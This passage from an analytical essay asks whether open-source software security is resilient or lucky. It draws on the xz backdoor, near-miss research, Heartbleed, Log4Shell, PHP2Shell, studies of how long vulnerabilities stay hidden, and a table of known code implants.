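Some invented numbers show how much the timing matters. Suppose that in each month after March there was a 30% chance that someone would find the backdoor. The chance that it stayed hidden for *t* months would then be 0.7^*t*, which is about 1% for a year but 34% for three months. For two of those three months, it would have been in the new Fedora and perhaps Ubuntu. Nobody knows the real monthly chance, but it is quite possible that someone would almost certainly have found the backdoor eventually, and that the attacker would have had ample time to use it first. The reply therefore gives good reason to think that the backdoor would not have stayed secret forever,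 but much less reason to think that *p* was low.

### How people judge near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley argue that organisations learn more easily from obvious failures than from near misses, because managers count a near miss as a success and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish this felt risk from statistical risk, which can be calculated. A manager may therefore relax even though harm is no less likely than before.

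In 2011 the three researchers published two experiments on protection against natural disasters. In the first, people, some of whom knew about an earlier near miss, decided whether to buy flood insurance. In the second, people decided whether to leave home as a hurricane approached. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that after a near miss, people chose less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. Specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same choices as the general public, so their expertise apparently did not protect them from the effect.

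The researchers then asked whether the effect depends on how people interpret the event. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) reproduces the summary of their 2012 paper, which covered household evacuations, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took greater risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions than the first group.

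Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses. The words describe how people see an event, so a "resilient" near miss may have been pure luck. Dillon thinks the two differ mostly in how severe the danger seems, while people's estimate of its likelihood stays much the same. According to AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, an article from an association of workplace-health specialists, the "vulnerable" reading only makes people as cautious as they would have been without hearing of a near miss. On that evidence, an alarming account of a lucky escape mainly removes false comfort and does not make people excessively careful.

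These experiments mostly measured what people said they would do in imagined situations, and real behaviour may differ. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's study of actual evacuations. In 1996, many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which missed them and hit North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm was only a minor factor in their decisions. A false alarm is not quite the same as a near miss, but the study is a reason to doubt that every harmless scare makes people careless.

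The xz case can easily be read as showing that the system worked, because an outsider caught the backdoor before it reached the main stable releases. It can also be read as a near failure, because the backdoor was already in the Fedora beta and the only person to catch it had given up on the first clue. The research suggests that seeing it as a success will tend to make people take fewer precautions, whether or not that reading is correct.

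The experiments cannot settle which reading is correct. The experimenters wrote their scenarios, so they knew that chance had saved the people in them. The two sides dispute whether chance did the same with xz, so it would be circular to dismiss the optimists as victims of a known bias. The experiments do give a reason to distrust the relief that follows a scare, including among experts. The first public reactions to xz leaned towards alarm, perhaps because Freund described the backdoor and the coincidences on the same day. That alarm may fade as people forget the details and remember only that nobody came to harm.

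### If luck is the explanation

One LWN reader wrote that the world had been very lucky, and another, AdamW, replied, "Or were we so lucky the last time it happened?" Schneier's belief that similar operations had already succeeded follows the same logic. This reasoning also assumes that there were other attackers to catch, and one lucky discovery is weak evidence about how many attempts went unnoticed.

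Freund thought there had probably been other attempts. Becoming a maintainer takes years and may not work, so it would have been sensible for a well-funded group to try it in several projects at once. Once the group controlled xz, it might have abandoned the other attempts, which would now be hard to recognise because plenty of genuine users also send rude messages to maintainers. Freund looked for other malicious programs that used the same feature of Linux's program loader as the xz backdoor, and found little. That is modest evidence against close copies of the backdoor, but almost no evidence against implants that work differently.

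If luck explains the good outcome, people should find backdoors mainly because attackers make mistakes. A backdoor might be caught because it slows a machine down, crashes a program or leaves traces during a careless break-in, while a better-made one would pass review and routine testing. The known backdoors would be clumsier than the unknown ones. People should also keep finding serious flaws that have sat in widely used software for years, including some old backdoors.

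The optimists would have a stronger case if reviewers and automated tools regularly caught quiet implants soon after release, before anyone noticed odd behaviour. Freund's discovery would then look much less exceptional. Their case would also be stronger if a thorough search of widely used software found no implants, and the searchers had shown they could detect ones planted as a test. The most likely explanation would then be that there were few to find.

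## How much harm was done and what limited it

A flaw that someone finds late or by accident may still do little damage. Nobody has identified a victim of the xz backdoor, so there is little harm to measure. There is much more to measure from Heartbleed and Log4Shell, and from PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP that became public in October 2026. In each of these three cases, the known damage is small compared with the number of machines at risk.

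There are three main explanations for why the harm appears limited. Operators may have repaired their machines before attackers reached them. The flaws may have been hard to exploit reliably. Or attackers may have had easier ways in, or used the flaws so quietly that nobody noticed. Only fast repair clearly supports the optimists, because it should help next time too. If a flaw is hard to exploit, that is mostly luck, since the next one may be easy. Quiet use would mean the harm was greater than it looks.

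Unrepaired machines can help separate these explanations. If repairs limited the harm, attackers should have kept breaking into the machines that remained vulnerable. If most of those machines escaped too, something else protected them, or nobody was looking.

### How fast operators repaired Heartbleed

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning the web on 9 April 2014, two days after Heartbleed became public. Their program sent each server a heartbeat message with no content. Repaired servers ignored it, while vulnerable ones replied with random padding, so the team could count vulnerable servers without reading anyone's memory. They tested the million most popular sites, as well as random samples of 1% of public internet addresses, which they drew repeatedly. A bug made the program record some unfinished tests as safe. The team estimated the rate of these false negatives at 6.5% to 10.5%,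 so the true figures are slightly higher than the ones below.

The team estimated that 24–55% of popular encrypted sites were vulnerable at the start. The upper limit is based on the 60% of encrypted sites that supported the heartbeat. Of those, 91% ran affected server software, which gives about 55%. The lower limit is based on an earlier survey in which 32.6% of sites supported protocol versions that OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the heartbeat. Of those, 72.7% ran affected software, which gives about 24%.

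| Date in 2014 | Popular encrypted sites still vulnerable | All encrypted web servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April (publication) | 24–55% | No estimate |
| 9 April | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| 4 June | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The largest sites moved fastest. All but five of the top 100 were safe within 22 hours, and all 100 were safe within 48. About 2 million servers were still vulnerable two days after publication, more than half of them in ten networks that mostly belonged to hosting companies. Progress slowed sharply after two weeks, but when a few of those hosting companies acted in late April, the share of vulnerable servers fell by almost half in a day.

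Operators managed this despite a badly coordinated announcement. Google, Cloudflare and Akamai had protected their systems in advance, but the developers of Ubuntu and the equipment makers Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw along with everyone else. The researchers think this delayed repairs.

Three weeks after publication, the team tested whether emailing operators would speed up repairs. They randomly split the contacts responsible for about 150,000 vulnerable machines into two groups and emailed one group nine days before the other. Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had begun repairs, meaning at least one of their machines was safe. The figure for the group not yet emailed was 26.8%, so the emails produced a relative increase of 47%. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. Several had missed particular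 machines or did not control them directly, so publicity alone would not have helped much.

A trusted company issues a certificate to confirm that a secret key belongs to a particular server. Anyone who had stolen the key through Heartbleed could still impersonate the server after the flaw was repaired, until the operator changed the key and cancelled the old certificate. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% repaired the flaw within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% kept the same key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% cancelled the old certificate. So only about 9% of the sites vulnerable on 9 April changed their key. These were the slower sites, and more careful operators had probably completed all these steps before the first scan. Even so, the repair curve makes the recovery look more complete than it was.

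### Searching old traffic for earlier attacks

The researchers searched stored network traffic for attempts to exploit Heartbleed before the bug was made public. The traffic came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the International Computer Science Institute, a US government supercomputing centre, and a honeypot (a decoy computer that records attacks) on Amazon's cloud. The researchers found no such attempts, which they called strong evidence that nobody had scanned the internet widely for vulnerable servers during the periods they could check.

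The traffic records cover less than a third of the 754 days that Heartbleed was in released software before it was made public, even if a day counts as covered when just one of the four sites was recording. The Berkeley laboratory had kept traffic from February and March of 2012 and 2013, and then from late January 2014 onward. The honeypot had been recording since November 2013, and the other two sites had only 2014 traffic.

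They are also much more likely to show attackers who try many servers than attackers who choose a few. If an attacker tries a random share *s* of the world's encrypted web servers, and the four sites have *k* of those servers in total, the chance that at least one attempt appears in the records is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. After publication, attackers tried 217 machines at three of the sites, so 200 is a reasonable guess for *k*. An attacker who tried 1% of the world's servers would have had an 87% chance of appearing. The team's figures imply a total of about 34 million servers, so an attacker who tried 1,000 of them would have had a chance of about 0.6%, and only on days when the sites were recording. A spy agency that tried only a few hundred mail servers would almost certainly not have appeared in the records.

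The records for the weeks after publication are more informative. The first attempt came from the University of Latvia, 21 and a half hours after the announcement. By the end of April the team had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 sources, but about two-thirds of the attempts came from two services that people used to check whether sites were vulnerable. Only seven attackers succeeded, against twelve machines.

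### What Heartbleed is known to have cost

Some confirmed thefts were small. Attackers took about $6,500 in bitcoin from twelve customers of BTCJam, which later returned the money. Attackers also stole the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from the Canada Revenue Agency. The worst case commonly linked to Heartbleed is the 2014 theft of data on 4.5 million patients from Community Health Systems, an American hospital company. TrustedSec, a security firm, cited a person close to the investigation and said the attackers got in by using Heartbleed to steal login details from a network device. Community Health Systems did not mention Heartbleed in its own announcement.

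There are also claims that someone used the flaw before April 2014. Bloomberg reported that month, from unnamed sources, that the US National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to gather intelligence. The agency denied this. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed to traffic that one network operator had logged in November 2013 and that resembled a Heartbleed attack. Nobody has confirmed either claim. The four sites' records cannot rule them out, because those sites would probably have missed such selective use.

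Heartbleed was simple to exploit, so difficulty did not limit the harm. Fast repair is a good explanation for the largest sites, since nearly all of the top 100 were safe by the time the first attack reached Berkeley, although the researchers suspect that attackers had targeted popular sites before the broad scans began. But repair cannot explain why so little seems to have happened to the 2 million servers that were still vulnerable on the second day. Many were probably not worth attacking, and each attack returned only whatever happened to be in memory. Or thefts may have gone unnoticed, because servers did not normally record heartbeat messages. On the evidence, repair protected the most important sites after publication, but the two years before publication remain largely unexamined.

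### Log4Shell

Log4Shell should have been worse. It gave attackers control of a server, and Cloudflare found an attempt to exploit it from 1 December 2021, more than a week before the official fix.

In July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board reported that Log4Shell had been exploited less than predicted and that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw. The board had spoken to nearly 80 organisations and individuals but found no authoritative source on how much exploitation had taken place. Security companies could offer examples from their own customers, many organisations did not collect the information, and reporting was largely voluntary. The board's reassuring findings therefore rest on what a fairly small group of well-informed people had noticed.

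Much of the measurable harm was lost staff time. One US cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly a year's work for 18 people, and had put off other important work. Staff had to find Log4j before they could fix anything, and it was often inside products that outside companies had built. The lost time counts as harm even if no one ever attacked the department, though it is far from a catastrophe.

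The board called Log4Shell an "endemic" vulnerability and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Later evidence fits that forecast. In November 2022 the US government disclosed that attackers sponsored by Iran had entered a federal agency that February, through a server that still had the flaw two months after the fix. They installed software to mine cryptocurrency and stole login details. Sonatype, which runs the main public store of Java packages, reported that about 13% of Log4j downloads in 2025 were still of versions with the flaw, although a safe version had been free to download for four years. That figure counts downloads, not running servers, and automated systems may fetch the same old version many times.

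Repair was fast where people knew they had Log4j and could update it themselves, but slow elsewhere, so it can explain only part of the good outcome. Differences between targets also limited the harm. Sending the malicious text took no skill, but the result depended on which version of Java the server ran, how the program used Log4j, and whether the server could connect to the attacker's machine. Sophos, a security company, argued in January 2022 that the speed of the response and the need to adapt the attack to each program had helped to prevent mass abuse.

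Known attackers often used Log4Shell for modest purposes such as mining cryptocurrency. Miners may just have been easier to catch, because mining slows a server down and somebody eventually investigates. A spy who used the flaw to get in, created an ordinary account and then stopped using the flaw would be much harder to detect. The best explanation of the evidence is that quick repair and the difficulty of exploiting the flaw both limited the harm, but without reliable data nobody can say how much use went undetected.

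### PHP2Shell: an old problem that stalled

PHP builds web pages on the server, and by common estimates more than 70% of websites use it. The two PHP2Shell flaws let a stranger run commands on some of those servers without logging in. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), they affected every PHP version from 5.4.0 onwards. Version 5.4.0 came out in March 2012, the same month as the version of OpenSSL that introduced Heartbleed.

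The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the flaws worked. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. If a request hit the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. Where PHP ran inside the Apache web server, a common arrangement, an attacker could trigger this on default settings before the site's own code started. In the second flaw, a fatal error left PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then use after PHP had released it.

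PHP's developers had known about part of this for two years. In 2024 the French company Quarkslab carried out the first outside security audit of PHP in years, with money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. A developer fixing one of Quarkslab's findings noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw. The team suspected it might be exploitable but found no way to exploit it, and other problems seemed more urgent.

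They tried to fix it, but every approach broke existing programs, gave attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure".

The public account of the audit gave no hint of the trouble. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes two months of work, limited by budget to the most critical code. The PHP project announced at the time that it had addressed all the issues. That could be true of the 27 findings in Quarkslab's report, which did not include the memory-limit flaw, but a reader would reasonably have concluded that the developers had no serious problem left to fix. A message on Openwall (2025), a site that hosts security mailing lists, pointed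 out that one numbered flaw from 2024 was still unpublished. That flaw has no known connection to PHP2Shell.

Two teams using AI then showed how dangerous the problem was. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted models. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. The Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent, but *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) places Calif's discovery within OpenAI's programme, so the two teams may have used similar tools. Either way, attackers with comparable models might have found the flaw around the same time.

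This history doesn't fully support either side. As the optimists would hope, routine checking of public code turned up the first signs of the flaw, and the discovery didn't depend on someone noticing a strange delay on a test machine, as it did with xz. But the discovery protected no one for two years because, although enough people were looking at the code, the project had no reliable way to turn a worrying observation into a fix.

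### The leak and the shutdowns

The developers took 71 days to release a fix after Calif's report, compared with six days for Heartbleed and sixteen for Log4Shell. They used part of that time to secretly share patches with large web hosts and software distributors, so that many sites would be safe as soon as the flaws became public. The plan worked until two days before the intended release.

On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and gave others clues for building their own attacks. Early the next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the patch in advance, published software containing the fix before the official release. According to the Foundation,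 attackers could now study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the Foundation the month before, publishing the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep. The last step of a ten-week international operation therefore depended on a few tired people. They delivered it, which is some evidence of resilience, but they had little room for error.

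At least one attacker seems to have started before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, gives the date as 17 October, three days before the leak, so the leak cannot explain the attempt. Either someone had stolen or passed on the details, or someone else had found the flaw.

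Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution on 21 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks did the same. Taking a site offline protects it even when no patch exists, provided the operator knows that the site runs PHP.

Many machines had no official patch. Greig cites an analysis that identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them used versions that the project no longer updates, and only 85,000 had been running the newest release available before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a fix.

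### Many attempts and few successes

Constantin reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked so far. The German cybersecurity agency found the flaws harder to exploit than it had expected.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* cites a laboratory in Delft whose honeypots had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 cases in which an attacker ran commands on his honeypots. He had set them up to make the attack easy, with a single process handling every request, so his results proved that exploitation was possible but did not show how often it would work on an ordinary server.

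Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed about 209,000 attempts and two successes, both from the same address. The company, which runs sensors across the internet, had raised its count of successes to six by 29 October. These figures show how little ordinary attackers achieved in the first week. They do not measure the success rate of skilled attackers, because many of the attempts probably used broken code copied from the internet and some sensors may not have been vulnerable.

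The sensors also show how easily an observer can miss early use. GreyNoise saw nothing related to PHP2Shell until the morning of 21 October, but Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October and OffSeq's decoys had received a suspicious request on the evening of 20 October. Someone with only GreyNoise's data would have concluded that nobody tried the flaws before release day. The Heartbleed researchers had four sites and incomplete records, so they may also have missed early attacks.

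OffSeq's decoys could record an attempted attack but could not run the attacker's code, so they could never have shown an attack succeeding. Decoys may also miss an attacker with a valuable, reliable exploit, who has good reason to use it only on chosen targets because each use risks exposing it.

### Reports of actual break-ins

Evidence from real organisations came more slowly and was less certain. On 23 October Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. Two days later it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in that way. The summary of *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) still describes attackers stealing password data from a European government body, apparently in the same incident,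 although the headline mentions only attempts.

*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a more detailed report from Dream, another security company, about a campaign that Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls, then narrowed the list to 240 by country and software version. They wrote their own version of the PHP2Shell attack for that type of firewall and combined it with a Linux flaw to gain full control. Dream counted 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October, within three days of the fix.

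On 22 of the 24, the attackers only installed a way to return later. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream thinks they obtained passwords, private keys and a full list of the organisation's users, but it could not establish how far they got inside. Its evidence includes the attackers' own logs, which record successful commands with full control, so its report is stronger than the one Unit 42 withdrew. However, no outside party has confirmed the report. CISA declined to comment, and Dream did not name the firewall's maker or the victim.

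If Dream is right, this campaign was far more dangerous than the hundreds of thousands of crude attempts the honeypots recorded. It also left most of its victims with no visible damage, so an owner of one of those 22 firewalls could have said in good faith that there was no evidence of harm.

### The situation by December

After the original fix, the developers disclosed a third related flaw in late October. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that they left it for a routine release because it required an unlikely combination of settings. In November they repaired seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that one of these was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell itself.

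phpAfterShell followed a few days later. Arghire (2026) explains in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that if something interrupts PHP while it is overwriting a visitor's stored session, an attacker who controls the new data may be able to run code. Operators who had updated in October and thought they were safe had to update again.

By 3 December people were asking whether the alarm had been excessive. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, poses the question as "real emergency or mass hysteria", which suggests there had been no wave of destructive break-ins. But a quiet November doesn't settle the question, because it would have looked much the same whether the shutdowns and urgent repairs prevented attacks or were unnecessary.

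### Why PHP2Shell did so little damage

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits coordinated disclosure with keeping many servers safe, but two sentences later writes, "We got lucky." The security analyst Adrian Sanabria put more weight on luck. He wrote in the week after the release that the public attack programs did not work and that the flaws were very tricky to exploit, but stressed that the luck had held only "so far".

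The evidence from the first weeks suggests that the difficulty of exploiting PHP2Shell limited the harm more than patching did. The best evidence comes from the honeypots. Some deliberately ran unpatched PHP, so fast patching cannot explain why so few attackers got in. Nor can it explain this for the many ordinary servers that had no patch available. If PHP2Shell had been as easy to exploit as Heartbleed, attackers could have used the leaked details against a large share of the web, starting before the official fix.

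That difficulty was a property of these two flaws, and in the terms used for *p* it was closer to a chance detail than a lasting defence. Some lasting defences did add to it, such as the way modern operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses, which makes memory flaws harder to use. But these defences slow attackers down without stopping the best of them. SC Media UK reports that the security company Trail of Bits had built an attack that worked on standard settings, on busy servers and despite the unpredictable addresses. Its chief executive called the attack "production-grade". The company has not released it, so the world's safety depended partly on a few capable people choosing to keep their work private.

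Fast repair may have mattered more as time went on. The difficulty of exploiting the flaw gave operators who could update days or weeks to do so before reliable attacks became common, time they did not have with Log4Shell. For the half of vulnerable systems that may never receive a patch, the delay helps only if their owners replace them or take them off the internet.

Covert use is harder to assess. The early attempt Amazon recorded and the campaign Dream described both suggest attackers who were more capable than most, and the firewall owners might never have known. A few such groups could do serious damage without causing the mass break-in people were watching for. There is too little evidence to say that this happened on a large scale, and no good way to rule it out.

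The honeypot results suggest that many sites could have stayed online through the first week without trouble. That does not make the shutdowns foolish, because operators did not have those results on the morning of 21 October, when the Calif video was circulating and the only official advice was to update immediately.

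## Whether hidden flaws are found by routine search or by accident

An ordinary security audit turned up the first signs of PHP2Shell, whereas Freund found the xz backdoor while investigating odd timing on a test machine. The difference matters because people can repeat an audit to look for the next flaw but can't count on another coincidence. Most of the evidence suggests that people find accidental vulnerabilities through deliberate but slow searching. Whether they find implants by search or by accident depends heavily on how patient the attacker was.

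### How people found Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found Heartbleed in March 2014 while reading OpenSSL's code line by line. He later said he looked because serious flaws in other encryption software had been published in the preceding weeks. Engineers at Codenomicon found it independently about two weeks later, while improving a tool that tests how programs handle encrypted connections. Both discoveries came from planned security work rather than from investigating a strange symptom.

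Heartbleed had been in released software for 737 days when Google found it, and a second discovery followed within 14 days. At a steady rate of one discovery per 737 days, the chance of a second in the next 14 days would have been 1 − e^(−14/737), or about 2%. More likely, the rate had risen because flaws in similar software had drawn experts to this kind of code. Optimists can cite that search as evidence of resilience, but it began about two years after Heartbleed was released, once flaws in other software had made the news.

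Near-simultaneous discovery also makes it more likely that an attacker found the flaw first. Two teams found it within weeks of each other, so it was probably not very hard to find, and attackers had been free to look since March 2012. If experts find the flaw at a rate *λ* per unit of effort, and attackers had already put *E* units into studying OpenSSL, the chance that at least one of them had found it is 1 − e^(−*λE*). The second discovery by honest researchers raises the best estimate of *λ*, and therefore of this chance. Nobody outside the spy agencies knows *E*, but OpenSSL was an obvious target for them.

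Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team reported Log4Shell to Apache on 24 November 2021. There is no detailed public account of how Chen found it, and no independent finder has come forward. The attacker whose activity Cloudflare recorded on 1 December may have found the flaw independently, or may have seen the repair that Apache's developers were already working on in a public repository.

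China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about Log4Shell. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require software suppliers to report flaws in their products to the government within two days. A researcher who reports a flaw in good faith may therefore also be informing a state that runs hacking operations.

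### How long vulnerabilities stay hidden

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects, including OpenSSL, PHP and the Linux kernel. A program estimated when each flaw was introduced by taking a weighted average of the dates when programmers had last changed the lines involved in its repair. The researchers checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origins others had already traced by hand. The errors for single flaws were large, with a standard deviation of about 930 days, but they mostly cancelled out, leaving an average error of 117 days. The researchers therefore relied only on averages over at least 20 flaws.

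The flaws lasted an average of 1,501 days, just over four years, and half lasted longer than 1,078 days. Chromium, the browser code Google Chrome is based on, averaged about two years, while OpenSSL averaged seven and PHP nearly eight.

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, with a flaw's chance of surviving *t* days equal to e^(−*t*/1501). Under this distribution, a flaw that has already lasted five years has about a 22% chance of being found and fixed in the next year, the same as one added yesterday. This is roughly what would happen if people came across flaws at random, whereas few flaws should outlast a complete, systematic pass through the code.

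By this standard, neither Heartbleed nor Log4Shell stayed hidden for an extraordinary length of time. Heartbleed was found early, since about three-quarters of OpenSSL's flaws would last longer. Log4Shell outlasted about 86% of flaws on the general curve, although the study covered only C and C++ code and Log4j is written in Java.

Dangerous flaws do not seem to be found sooner than others. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) measured the time from the change that introduced each of 6,464 kernel flaws to its repair, and found almost no association with severity scores. Only 58% of the flaws had a score, and the kernel's developers argue that severity depends on how each machine uses the kernel, so the scores may be a poor guide to danger.

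Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) gives averages between 847 and 1,473 days for different collections of packages. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* gives 218 weeks, but its method probably overstates the time. All these figures leave out flaws that nobody has found, so *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) treats its estimates for encryption libraries as lower bounds.

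### Whether searching has improved

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of repaired flaws rose by about 43 days a year, although optimists expect flaws to be found sooner as tools and funding improve. The rise could be good news if programmers were adding fewer flaws and searchers were clearing an old backlog, but the distribution of lifetimes should then have changed shape, and it did not. The researchers thought it more likely that programmers were adding flaws at least as fast as they were fixing them. They also found that fuzzers had not significantly shortened the lifetimes of memory flaws, which weakens the case for treating OSS-Fuzz as strong evidence of resilience.

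A fairer test is to group flaws by the year they entered the code, as Qu (2026) did for the Linux kernel in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*. Kernel developers often label a fix with the change that introduced the bug, and Qu collected 125,183 such pairs. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, and 13.5% lasted more than five. Of the known bugs introduced in 2018, developers fixed 54% within a year, compared with 69% for 2022.

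This apparent progress may not be real, because the 2022 bugs have had four fewer years to come to light. Qu counted 11,090 of them. If about 3,100 more turn up, the share fixed within a year will fall to 54%, and the improvement will disappear. Qu's 2010 figure of 0% isn't a useful comparison, because kernel developers rarely used the label before about 2013, so a bug added and fixed in 2010 would usually be missing from the data.

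It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* points out that Qu counted bugs of every kind. Only 158 of the records carry a number from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs often crash a program or annoy a user, who then complains, while a vulnerability may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it. That may be why Alexopoulos and colleagues measured a much longer average for kernel vulnerabilities, about 4.7 years.

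### How often two people find the same flaw

Codenomicon would have reported Heartbleed even if Mehta had not found it. Two 2017 studies estimated how often a second party independently finds the same flaw, and their results differ by a factor of about three.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined 207 exploits, programs that attack a particular flaw, from a private group that kept its discoveries secret. It compared the group's records with public disclosures. On average, the flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found them. In a typical year, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's collection.

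*Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, searched for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android. It estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were found independently at least twice within a year. For Android, the figure reached about 14% within 60 days and 20% within 90.

The studies drew on different flaws. The group RAND studied wanted exploits that would keep working, so it had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr and his colleagues looked at products whose vendors pay outsiders to report flaws, where many people search the same code with similar tools. The teams also counted different events. A vendor's records can show that two people privately reported the same flaw before a fix appeared, but RAND could count only discoveries that became public. If a second spy agency had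 secretly held one of the group's flaws, RAND's data would not have included that discovery.

Even by the higher estimate, at most one in five flaws is known to have been found again within a year. That is too few to assume that someone else would soon have found any given flaw.

### How known implants came to light

People who plant flaws in code try to keep them hidden, so the lifetimes of accidental flaws may be a poor guide to the lifetimes of implants. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, modelled two extremes. He assumed that developers notice an obvious implant when they edit any part of its file, but a well-disguised one only when they edit the line that contains it.

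Lohn then measured how often developers made such edits and fitted the results to P = A(1 − e^(−*λn*)), where P is the share of files or lines edited after *n* new versions, *λ* is the speed of editing, and A is the share that developers will ever edit. For Firefox's main C++ code, his figures imply that ten new versions would expose about 83% of obvious implants but 24% of disguised ones. In glibc, a library that most Linux programs use, developers changed only about 1% of lines per version.

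Some code never changes, so the more versions an implant has survived, the more likely it is to be in a part that nobody edits. In Lohn's model, its chance of discovery therefore falls with age, unlike the steady chance that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for ordinary flaws. An edit can also delete an implant without anyone noticing it. The model leaves out discovery through testing or by catching attackers in the act, which is how several of the best-known implants were found.

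| Implant | Time before exposure | What exposed it | Kind of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, 2003 | About a day | An automatic comparison showed a change that nobody had approved | Routine check |
| Dual_EC, 2006 | About 1 year to a public warning, 7 to strong evidence | Cryptographers showed how it could hide a backdoor, and leaked documents later pointed to a real one | Outside analysis, then a leak |
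| Juniper firewalls, 2012 | About 3 years | Juniper reviewed its own code | Routine check, by Juniper's account |
| NetSarang server software, 2017 | About 2½ weeks | A financial company noticed odd network requests | Victim's investigation |
| event-stream, 2018 | About 6 weeks | The implant used an outdated function that triggered a warning | Attacker's mistake |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 9 months | FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network | Victim's investigation |
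| PHP repository, 2021 | Hours | Developers read new changes as they arrived | Routine check |
| xz, 2024 | 33 days | Freund investigated unexpected processor use | Attacker's mistake and chance |
| chalk, debug and other npm packages, 2025 | About 2 hours | Automatic scanning and failed builds | Routine check and attacker's mistake |
| axios, an npm package, 2026 | About 3 hours | Automatic scanning | Routine check |

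In the 2003 case, an intruder altered a public copy of the Linux kernel's code. One new line appeared to check whether a user was the administrator, but because one character was missing, it made the user the administrator. An automatic comparison with the main repository showed that the change had no approval, so nobody needed to spot the trick. In 2021, an intruder added a backdoor to PHP under the names of two leading developers and labelled the changes as typo fixes. PHP's developers caught the changes and removed the code before any release included it.

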